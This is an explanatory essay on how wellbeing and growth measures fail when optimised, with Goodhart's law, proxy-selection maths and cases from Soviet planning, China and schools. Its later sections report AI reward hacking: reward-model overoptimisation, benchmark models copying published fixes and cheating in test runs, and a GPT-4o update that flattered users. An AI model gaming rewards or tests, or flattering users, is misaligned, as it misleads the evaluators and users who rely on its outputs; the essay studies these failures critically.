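Life satisfaction answers cannot go above 10, whereas real GDP can grow without limit. By the cross-country formula, Finland's average would reach 10 after a roughly 1,900-fold rise in income, which would take about 54 years at 15 percent annual growth. Many people would reach 10 much sooner, because they already answer 8 or 9. Further improvements in their lives would then not show up in the data unless those improvements changed how people use the scale.

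Total WELLBYs can keep growing after life satisfaction ratings stop rising, because they also count years lived. Someone who lives 80 years at a rating of 8 accumulates 640 WELLBYs, and living to 100 at the same rating brings the total to 800. In a very rich society, longer lives could therefore add more WELLBYs than extra consumption.

### Satisfaction without a sense of purpose

People can be satisfied with their lives and still feel that they lack meaning. Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries said yes more often than people in rich ones, even though they were much less satisfied with life. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analysed the answers and found that the difference in meaning disappears after accounting for religion. Stevenson concludes from this and similar evidence that income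 alone does little to give people a sense of meaning. This does not imply that income reduces it.

Surveys in Japan ask about *ikigai*, a person's sense of what makes life worth living. People with higher incomes report somewhat more of it, but the link is weaker than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life are much more strongly linked to *ikigai* than income is. A government that tracked only life satisfaction could miss a loss of purpose if rising incomes kept the ratings up.

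### Losing a job, and not needing one

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points on top of the effect of lost pay, according to research the Treasury cites, and people don't seem to get used to being unemployed. If one point of life satisfaction for a year is valued at £13,000, that is a loss of about £6,000 a year, though Kaiser and Lepinteur's results make the amount very uncertain. Marinescu adds in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that losing a job significantly raises the risk of death.

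These studies compare people with and without jobs in societies where most adults are expected to work. An unemployed person today may feel ashamed, see friends less often and worry about the future. Some of that might fade if few people had jobs and everyone had a secure income. Retirement is a partial comparison, because retired people are not expected to work. Stevenson cites research showing that lower-income workers report more purpose after they retire. But retirees have usually worked for decades first, and their friends are often retired too.

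Stevenson also expects AI in offices to follow the course of household appliances, first raising expectations and later freeing time. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners could have freed American women from much of their housework, but at first families came to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. Mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt that the work had lost its purpose, and it took decades for large numbers of them to find new roles in education, public life and paid work. The comparison is suggestive, but laws and customs also held women back, and office workers today face no exact equivalent.

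### Income without conditions

Trials of unconditional income give mixed results. In the largest American one, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that stress fell and food security improved, but only briefly, and that mental health was no better after the first year. Marinescu cites this trial as evidence that money alone doesn't necessarily raise wellbeing in the long run.

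Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018 points the other way. The government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. Recipients later rated their lives at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.8 in a control group. Most of the control group received benefits of a similar size, so the difference probably had more to do with security and freedom from paperwork than with extra cash. But fewer than a third of the people in either group answered the survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

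Both trials were temporary, and participants lived among neighbours who still worked. The trials show how some people respond to a few years of secure income, but a whole country may respond quite differently to a permanent end to paid work.

### Using AI at work and for company

AI may also affect wellbeing among people who keep their jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025), Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. They found no significant change in life satisfaction or mental health among workers in occupations more exposed to AI, relative to other workers. But workers who said they used AI themselves reported slightly lower life satisfaction. The data end before generative AI became common, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

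Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's feelings of loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Their longest experiment lasted a week.

Longer use may have different effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one made people better or worse off overall.

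## Why maximising an imperfect measure makes it fail

Energy capture, GDP, capability indices and life satisfaction each leave out something that matters, so a government that watches only one of them gets an incomplete picture. If it also tries to push that measure as high as it can, it may end up with less of what it wanted, because the easiest way to raise the number may be to sacrifice what the measure leaves out.

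### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for lifting its controls on lending, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down. Similar relationships failed in most rich countries. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In 1975 he joked in a footnote that a reliable statistical pattern will break down once a government tries to use it for control. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

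In the same decade, the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a school's budget depends on test scores, for example, the scores become a worse guide to learning, and pupils may also learn less because lessons narrow to what is tested. Goodhart's footnote covers only the first problem.

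Neither law holds for every flawed measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still ranks days correctly, so the day with the highest reading is still the hottest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that in AI training, too, the size of an error matters less than whether it favours particular behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which maximising a proxy can go wrong.

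### Selecting on noise

Suppose a ministry scores thousands of projects and funds the one with the highest score. Each score is the project's true value plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected true value of a project with score m is

m × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error and the true value have equal variance, a project that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. On average, the other 5 points are error. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is only 2.5.

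The ministry should still pick the project with the highest score, though it will be disappointed, and more so the more projects it considers. If true value and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 projects scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The wider search nearly doubles both the value of the chosen project and the amount by which its score overstates that value.

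That result depends on normal errors. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose large errors become a quarter as common each time their size doubles, while true values stay normal with a standard deviation of 1. A true value of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million projects, so a score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary project with an error of about 10. The expected true value is about 0.3 at a score of 10 and about 0.03 at a score of 100.

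Beyond some point, then, a higher score is a sign of a worse result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives results no better than average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising with the score. When they tested two AI systems that score chatbot answers, the scores looked light-tailed.

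Price adjustments for AI could produce much more extreme errors, since Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment raised $251 billion of AI output to $31 trillion. An official who funded industries according to their real growth might mostly pick those with the most extreme price adjustments.

### Leaving the range where the correlation held

A proxy can also fail because its relationship to the true benefit changes at high values. Suppose the true benefit of a score M is M − M²/100. A score of 10 brings a benefit of 9, so a researcher who had seen only scores up to 10 could reasonably think that benefit rises almost one for one with the score. But the benefit peaks at 25, when the score is 50, and falls to zero at a score of 100.

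Energy use partly fits this pattern, since its benefits level off far below American consumption. A planner with data only from poor countries would greatly overestimate the benefits of the next doubling in energy use.

### Acting on a correlate that is not a cause

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. Curiosity probably caused both the questions and the learning. The marks produce more questions but not more curiosity, and pointless questions take time from the lesson.

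Even someone who understands the causes correctly can change the relationship by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who puts windmills where the wind is strongest. Enough windmills will slow the wind, so the original measurements no longer apply.

### Gaming by others

Other people may have their own reasons to raise the number. According to a story that may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. People who game a measure can also exploit any of the other weaknesses. For example, an applicant who knows the ministry's scoring formula can look for the projects it overrates most.

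### Strong rewards for the measured task

A target can do harm even if nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks. If an extra hour is equally tiring on any task, she will spend it where it pays most. An employer who wants two tasks done must therefore reward an extra hour on each equally. If the employer can measure only one of them, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other.

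Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on test skills and 20 on teaching pupils to reason. Suppose also that the value to pupils is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, which is 20. After the school introduces a bonus for test scores, she spends 40 hours on test skills and 5 on reasoning. She works five more hours a week and scores go up, but the value to pupils falls to about 14.

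This helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to bonuses. The result holds only if people do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus and the tasks compete for effort. If a nurse who keeps better records also makes fewer mistakes, rewarding good records can improve both. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks in separate jobs, so that nobody neglects other work to earn a bonus.

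### Leaving goods out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a machine maximises only some of the things people care about. One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, but they compete for users' limited attention, which the paper models by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

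Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are real improvements, so a trial that ended midway would make the proxy look excellent. After that, each gain in revenue or quality causes losses that outweigh it.

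The loss in this example stops when diversity and wellbeing reach zero. The theorem covers cases in which a neglected good can fall much further. For any level of total value, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually push the total below it if at least one neglected good can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that all the goods draw on shared resources, so people cannot keep increasing one without giving up some of another. It also assumes that such trades eventually stop being worthwhile, as they do when each extra unit of a good is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the one before. Finally, it assumes that the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

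Economic growth weakens the assumption about shared resources, because it can increase the resources available. If the limit in the example rose from 100 to 400, the machine could reach a total of 28 even with no diversity or wellbeing. But few people would accept a community with no wellbeing just because the sum was higher. Growth also cannot expand every resource. It may multiply the supply of machines, but not the amount of land or the hours in a day.

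### Proxy and true reward in AI training

AI developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a chatbot to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is optimised too much for that score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on labels from the large one, then optimised answers to score highly on the proxies.

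The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still worked at 60,000.

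Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those they trained the proxy on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even when an answer is far too long. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. The researchers compared only two sizes of chatbot, and the larger one didn't over-optimise more than the smaller one.

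Proxy and true performance can also diverge when developers change a model's prompt (its instructions) instead of training it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi in which a prompt change raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The score rose because the model imitated wording, and the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Other proxies keep working when developers optimise for them, and the same paper describes conditions in which true performance rises steadily.

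### Why AI-driven growth raises the stakes

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these effects matter more when optimisation is more powerful, and AI makes that power easier to obtain. A ministry that once compared 100 projects could compare a million designs. If the errors in its estimates were normally distributed, it would still gain from the wider search, but if they were heavy-tailed, it would mostly pick designs it had overrated. Companies could use the same tools to search tax rules and subsidy formulas for loopholes. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not apply to AI systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the systems they studied could not do.

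Fast growth would also take economies outside the range of past data. At 15 percent a year, income doubles in five years and rises tenfold in less than 17. Nobody has observed life satisfaction in a country ten times richer than today's richest, so any forecast of it extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

The causes behind the old correlations could change too. Higher GDP has gone with better lives partly because most people earned wages from producing it and paid taxes that funded schools and hospitals. An automated economy could raise GDP without raising wages. A government that pursued GDP because it used to bring higher wages would then be relying on a correlation that no longer held.

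Institutions may adapt too slowly. Countries plan to adopt the 2025 accounting rules around 2030, by which time an economy growing 15 percent a year would have doubled. But AI could also make surveys, inspections and price data much cheaper. If measurement improves as fast as optimisation, more powerful optimisers won't necessarily make the problem worse.

### Limiting the pressure

The simplest remedy is to stop early, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing so. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in impossibly fine detail. With a suitable proxy and tight enough limits on its capabilities, the agent can still improve on the present.

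But a government can't tell where the peak is without measuring the true outcome separately. Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and Gao and colleagues found that this affected the true score in much the same way as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues show that such a penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because a few enormous scores can raise the average with hardly any change in behaviour. Capping the reward prevents this. A government could, for example, stop increasing officials' bonuses once growth reached 4 percent, so that they would gain nothing more by reporting 15 percent. The cap would also weaken their incentive to achieve growth above 4 percent that would help people.

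### Floors for other goods

Minimum levels work well in the website example. The following results come from maximising revenue and quality while keeping diversity and wellbeing at or above a set minimum.

| Floor for diversity and wellbeing | Revenue and quality, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 (starting level) | 1.0 | 16.0 |

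The floor doesn't have to be exactly right, since anything from 4 to 6 achieves nearly the best total. This makes floors attractive to a government that knows roughly what clean air or leisure is worth but can't price it precisely. However, the government still has to know which goods need protection and measure them. People will also tend to push each protected good down to its minimum and game its measure.

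Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider updating the objective as conditions change. If the machine doesn't waste resources, people can keep improving their situation by repeatedly telling it to maximise whatever they currently value most per unit of resources. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to keep its instructions up to date. A government that revises its statistics once a decade would struggle to do this.

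### Audits and independent measures

An audit checks the true outcome for a small sample. If a false report is worth $1,000 and inspectors check one report in 20, the fine must exceed $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable, even if every inspection detects it. Audits can also reveal failures that involve no cheating. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward during the training of AI models that do legal reasoning, because a fall towards zero is a warning. A statistical office could do the same by regularly comparing a headline index with detailed interviews in a few randomly chosen towns.

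Manheim suggests keeping some measures secret, choosing them at random or deciding on them only afterwards. These methods make gaming harder, but they also make it harder for people to know what they should do, and they can seem unfair. Secrecy suits spot checks better than a country's main economic goal, which voters need to be able to judge.

Using several measures helps most when their errors are independent. With one measure and equal variances, a score of 10 implied an expected true value of 5. If four such measures average 10 and their errors are independent, the expected true value is 8. It falls to about 6.2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5 if all four measures share the same error. A survey of life satisfaction is therefore a better check on GDP than the Human Development Index, which includes income.

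A single enormous error can still dominate an average, so the median is safer when errors are heavy-tailed. Four measures whose errors are unrelated in ordinary data can also fail together, because a powerful optimiser will look for the few actions that raise all four without doing any good.

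## What happened when governments and companies optimised each measure

Governments and companies have already tied rewards to most of these measures or closely related ones. Some of the resulting failures came from faulty measurement, as when factories reported goods they had not made. In others, the numbers were accurate enough, but the government had chosen a bad goal or a bad way to reach it, so a better measure would not have helped.

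No state has tried to maximise energy capture. The nearest cases are campaigns for physical output, which takes energy to produce, and a Chinese campaign to use less energy per unit of GDP.

### Soviet output plans

From the late 1920s, Soviet planners gave every factory and farm an output quota. Most industrial quotas were in roubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were in weight or volume. *Forging Success* (2010), by the economic historian Mark Harrison, reports that a factory director who missed a month's quota by 1 percent typically lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary.

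Soviet output and consumption both grew. Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002) puts Soviet output per head at about a fifth of the American level in 1929 and a little over a third in 1973, after which it stopped catching up. But official figures exaggerated the gains, putting national output in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the CIA estimated 5.8 times. The two totals covered somewhat different activities, so false reports explain only part of the gap.

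Court and Communist Party archives show how Soviet managers hid shortfalls in output. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August quota, but it didn't finish the work until 15 September. It reported September's quota complete on 2 October and finished it on 15 October. In between, it won third prize in a national contest, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble. At the end of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

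False reports covered 22 percent of the plan on average in the cases where the party's records allow a calculation. These cases were serious enough to reach Moscow, so they don't show how much an ordinary factory cheated. Harrison finds that the known cases came in waves, the largest in 1960. Economists had once assumed that managers cheated about equally every year, which would have inflated the reported level of output but not its growth rate.

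One scandal from that wave began with Nikita Khrushchev's promise to match American meat consumption by 1965. Annual meat deliveries would have had to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. In Riazan, the province that led the campaign, farms slaughtered their herds and even horses. Officials counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces and reported future deliveries as already made. The meat never reached consumers, and the province's party leader shot himself. Accurate figures would have exposed the shortfall sooner, but no method of counting could have made the target achievable.

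### The 1958 steel drive

China made similar mistakes on a much larger scale. In 1958 Mao Zedong wanted to overtake Britain in industrial output, so the government set out to double steel production within the year and gave communes quotas for steel and grain. Millions of people who knew nothing about metallurgy left the fields to run small furnaces, as Fourie describes in *What was the Great Leap Forward?* Local leaders won praise for reporting high figures and risked punishment for doubting them.

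The government announced output of about 11 million tonnes, above the target, then admitted in 1959 that 3 million tonnes of it were unfit for industry. The drive did produce some useful metal. In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (2011), the historian Donald Wagner distinguishes the mass campaign, which lasted a few months and failed almost completely, from small industrial plants that used established methods. Those plants made 4 million tonnes of pig iron in 1958.

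The famine that followed killed an estimated 30 million people. The reference publisher EBSCO lists several causes, including the loss of farm labour, bad weather and inflated production figures. Officials claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, which the government later revised to 200 million. The state based the amount of grain it took from villages partly on such claims. Yet the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated in 2015 that the 1959 harvest was still large enough to prevent mass starvation. False figures led the state to take too much grain, but continuing to take it while villagers starved was also a deliberate policy.

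### Power cuts to meet an energy target

In 2006 China set a target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by 20 percent in five years, after it had risen for several years. The central government divided the target among the provinces, and local leaders who missed their share could lose their chance of promotion.

China's energy use per unit of GDP had fallen 19.1 percent by 2010, according to Jia's *China releases more realistic energy saving and carbon emission reductions*. Efficiency programmes and the closure of outdated plants produced much of this reduction, but some local governments had fallen behind. Hebei province achieved a cut of only 0.9 percent in the first half of 2010, according to The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* (2010).

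Hebei's Anping county then cut power to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours every three days, according to Inside Climate News' *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency*. The main hospital had to close every fourth day and farmers struggled to irrigate their fields, China Daily (2010) reported. The county restored power to households after a public outcry. The Electricity Forum's *China meets energy goals with blackouts* describes factories elsewhere that lost grid power and switched to their own, dirtier generators.

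Several Chinese provinces finished almost exactly on target, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Indicators of Energy Consumption in the Eleventh Five-year Plan by Region*.

| Province | Target cut in energy per unit of GDP | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 20% | 20.00% |
| Liaoning | 20% | 20.01% |
| Hebei | 20% | 20.11% |
| Jilin | 22% | 22.04% |
| Beijing | 20% | 26.59% |

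Results this close to the target could mean that officials adjusted the figures, and Jin et al. (2013) note doubts about the figures' credibility. Overstating GDP would have made the target easier to meet, because the measure divides energy use by GDP. But officials would also have finished just past the target if they cut power until they reached it and then restored supply.

Reducing energy use per unit of GDP over five years was a reasonable goal. Most of the harm came from a fixed deadline and from rules that let officials count closing a hospital as saving energy. The central government rebuked local officials for cutting off households. It set the next five-year target at a 16 percent reduction and, as Jin et al. describe, divided the target more fairly among provinces and introduced an early-warning system.

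### Promotion for growth in China

China's Communist Party has also judged local leaders by economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies had grown faster. But in 2012 Victor Shih and colleagues found that connections, rather than growth, helped politicians rise within the party's Central Committee, so the incentive may have been weaker near the top.

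The World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in four decades. The fall in poverty also appears in household surveys and is consistent with longer lives, so inflated GDP figures can't explain it. Growth targets weren't the only cause, because the government also let farmers sell their crops, opened the country to trade and allowed people to move to factory jobs. Growth also brought severe air and water pollution, which the growth figures left out. In 2013 the party told its personnel officials to stop ranking leaders by GDP growth alone.

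Local governments also reported growth that had not happened. Provincial GDP figures should add up to the national total, but Chen, Chen and colleagues found in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019) that their sum has been about 5 percent too high since the mid-2000s. The statisticians who produce the provincial figures depend on local governments for their pay and promotion. The National Bureau of Statistics knows the figures are inflated and corrects them before it publishes national GDP.

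Chen and colleagues tested those corrections by comparing reported output with value-added tax receipts, which are harder to invent because the tax office has to collect the money. The corrections looked about right until 2007 or 2008, then became too small. In a second test, they worked out how local GDP had moved with night lights, electricity use, rail freight, trade and tax revenue before 2008, then used that relationship to predict later GDP. This also suggested that the corrections had become too small.

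The tax data imply that growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than reported. Over six years, that would make the economy about a tenth smaller than the official figure. Growth would still have been about 6 percent a year, fast enough to double the economy in 12 years, so poverty could still have fallen a lot.

In 2017, three other economists, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, used night lights to decide how much weight to give other indicators, and found that Chinese growth might be higher than reported. The size of the national error is therefore uncertain. Local manipulation is much better established. In 2017, the governor of Liaoning admitted that his province had faked its fiscal figures for years.

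### Comparing reported growth with lights at night

Satellite images also make it possible to compare countries. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies, but 4 percent more in autocracies. If light and output are related in the same way everywhere, the autocracies are overstating their growth by a third. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) estimates the exaggeration at about 35 percent. By that estimate, an autocracy that reports 5 percent growth would, on average, have grown 3.7 percent.

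Autocracies might differ in other ways, such as having more heavy industry, which can raise output without adding much light. Martinez allows for many such differences. The timing also suggests manipulation. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the excess is concentrated in investment and government spending. He found no such exaggeration in trade, which other countries also record. In China, too, Chen and colleagues find a large gap between local and national figures for investment and almost none for consumption. Widespread exaggeration is therefore likely, but 35 percent is an average and need not apply to any particular country.

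### Teaching to the test

In 1996 Chicago's school authorities began putting schools with low test scores on probation. Pupils in some grades also had to pass the tests to move up a grade. The economist Brian Jacob found that reading and maths scores rose sharply, but that pupils made no similar gains on a state test with lower stakes. Schools placed more pupils in special education, which could keep their scores out of the results, and teachers gave less attention to science and social studies.

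Some teachers changed their students' test answers. Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with unusual runs of identical answers and sudden score gains that vanished the following year. They estimated in 2003 that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

Rewarding test scores did bring some real learning elsewhere. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, schools across the United States faced penalties if too few pupils passed state tests. Thomas Dee and Jacob judged the results by a separate national test that carried no penalties. Schools had little reason to coach pupils for it, so it could be used to distinguish learning from test preparation. Scores clearly improved in maths among nine- and ten-year-olds, but not in reading.

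### AI leaderboards and benchmarks

AI developers compete for high places in public rankings, which attract customers, investors and press coverage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known rankings, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good models had scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

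The large companies also received far more of the visitors' questions and votes, which they could use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the site's organisers disputed parts of the study. Llama 4 was a clearer example, because a version tuned for conversation reached second place while the version Meta released came 32nd.

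Coding benchmarks use fixed tests instead of votes, but developers have had trouble with those too. OpenAI long reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, but stopped for reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI also tested three leading models from different companies, and all three could reproduce published fixes or exact task details from memory.

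OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Top scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

Broken tasks can also make models look worse than they are. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require a function name that the instructions never mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected both kinds of error. It found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that the model solved only 237 of those again without access to the source. It repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, removed 89 and cut models off from the internet. The best model then solved 99.4 percent of the remaining tasks, which suggests that models had become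 very good at this kind of work even though the old scores were unreliable.

Another way to limit gaming is to grade models on cases they can't see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this after giving models hours to work on problems such as designing an aircraft. Solutions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the ones the models could test against. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon the gap was 35 points, and it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the visible cases had counted. The two rankings were still very similar (correlation 0.96), so fitting the visible cases inflated scores much more than it changed the order.

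Deliberate cheating seems fairly rare in these tests. Cole and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials, and tampering with the grading system never raised a score. In an audit of a different benchmark, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that 24 of 500 successful runs by its developers' own model were unearned, for example because the model found the expected answer in a setup file.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

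In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour posts that started conversations among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research finding that such contact was good for people's wellbeing. The company couldn't measure wellbeing directly, so it scored posts by how people responded. According to documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30. Posts with high predicted scores reached more people, which gave publishers and politicians a reason to provoke responses.

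Arguments produce many comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage and having unhealthy effects on politics and news. A political party in Poland told them it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. These accounts come from documents released by a whistleblower, so they may not give a balanced picture, and political anger had many other causes. But when Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020, its data scientists saw less misinformation and disturbing content, with no drop in user activity, according to *The Washington Post*.

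Facebook could have checked wellbeing more directly. In late 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of users to leave the site for four weeks. These users reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed. The experiment measured the effect of leaving Facebook entirely, so it can't show whether the new ranking helped or harmed people.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

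OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within four days.

OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings showed whether users liked an answer, which is often useful, but people also like being told they are right. OpenAI concluded that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

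The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company released the model anyway. The ratings were a poor measure of what was good for users, and OpenAI was also wrong to trust them over its testers. It later said that it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.

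### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness

Bhutan has gone further than most countries in making wellbeing an official goal. Its king declared in the 1970s that gross national happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote gross national happiness. The national index is broader than average life satisfaction, covering nine areas of life that include health, education, culture, use of time and living standards. People count as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of these areas. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022.

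Health, schooling and incomes improved too, and in 2023 Bhutan left the United Nations' list of least developed countries. But youth unemployment exceeded 25 percent in 2022, and many young people moved abroad, mostly to Australia. The American television programme *60 Minutes* reported in 2024 that about 9 percent of the population had left since the pandemic.

The index covers only people who live in Bhutan, so it can rise if the least satisfied people leave, even if no one's life improves. It also leaves out the roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people who fled or were driven out around 1990, long before the first survey.

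Emigration doesn't prove that the pursuit of happiness failed, because Australian wages are far higher and Bhutan's schools teach in English, which makes it easier for graduates to leave. The government has kept the index but now puts more emphasis on growth. Under its five-year plan, the government aims to raise GDP to $5 billion by 2029, about twice the 2022 level. It is also building a new city to attract foreign investment. It has mainly used the index to guide plans and screen policies, much as New Zealand and Wales use their wellbeing laws, so Bhutan is weak evidence of what would happen if officials' careers depended on reported happiness.

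### Vaccination targets that worked

In 1967, when smallpox still infected at least 10 million people a year, the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. At first, many countries aimed to vaccinate 80 percent of their people. The number of vaccinations was a poor guide to progress, because vaccinators could meet their quotas by revaccinating schoolchildren who were easy to reach. The campaign therefore sent separate teams to look for the scar that a successful vaccination leaves.

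Managers of the smallpox eradication programme also paid more attention to the number of cases. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

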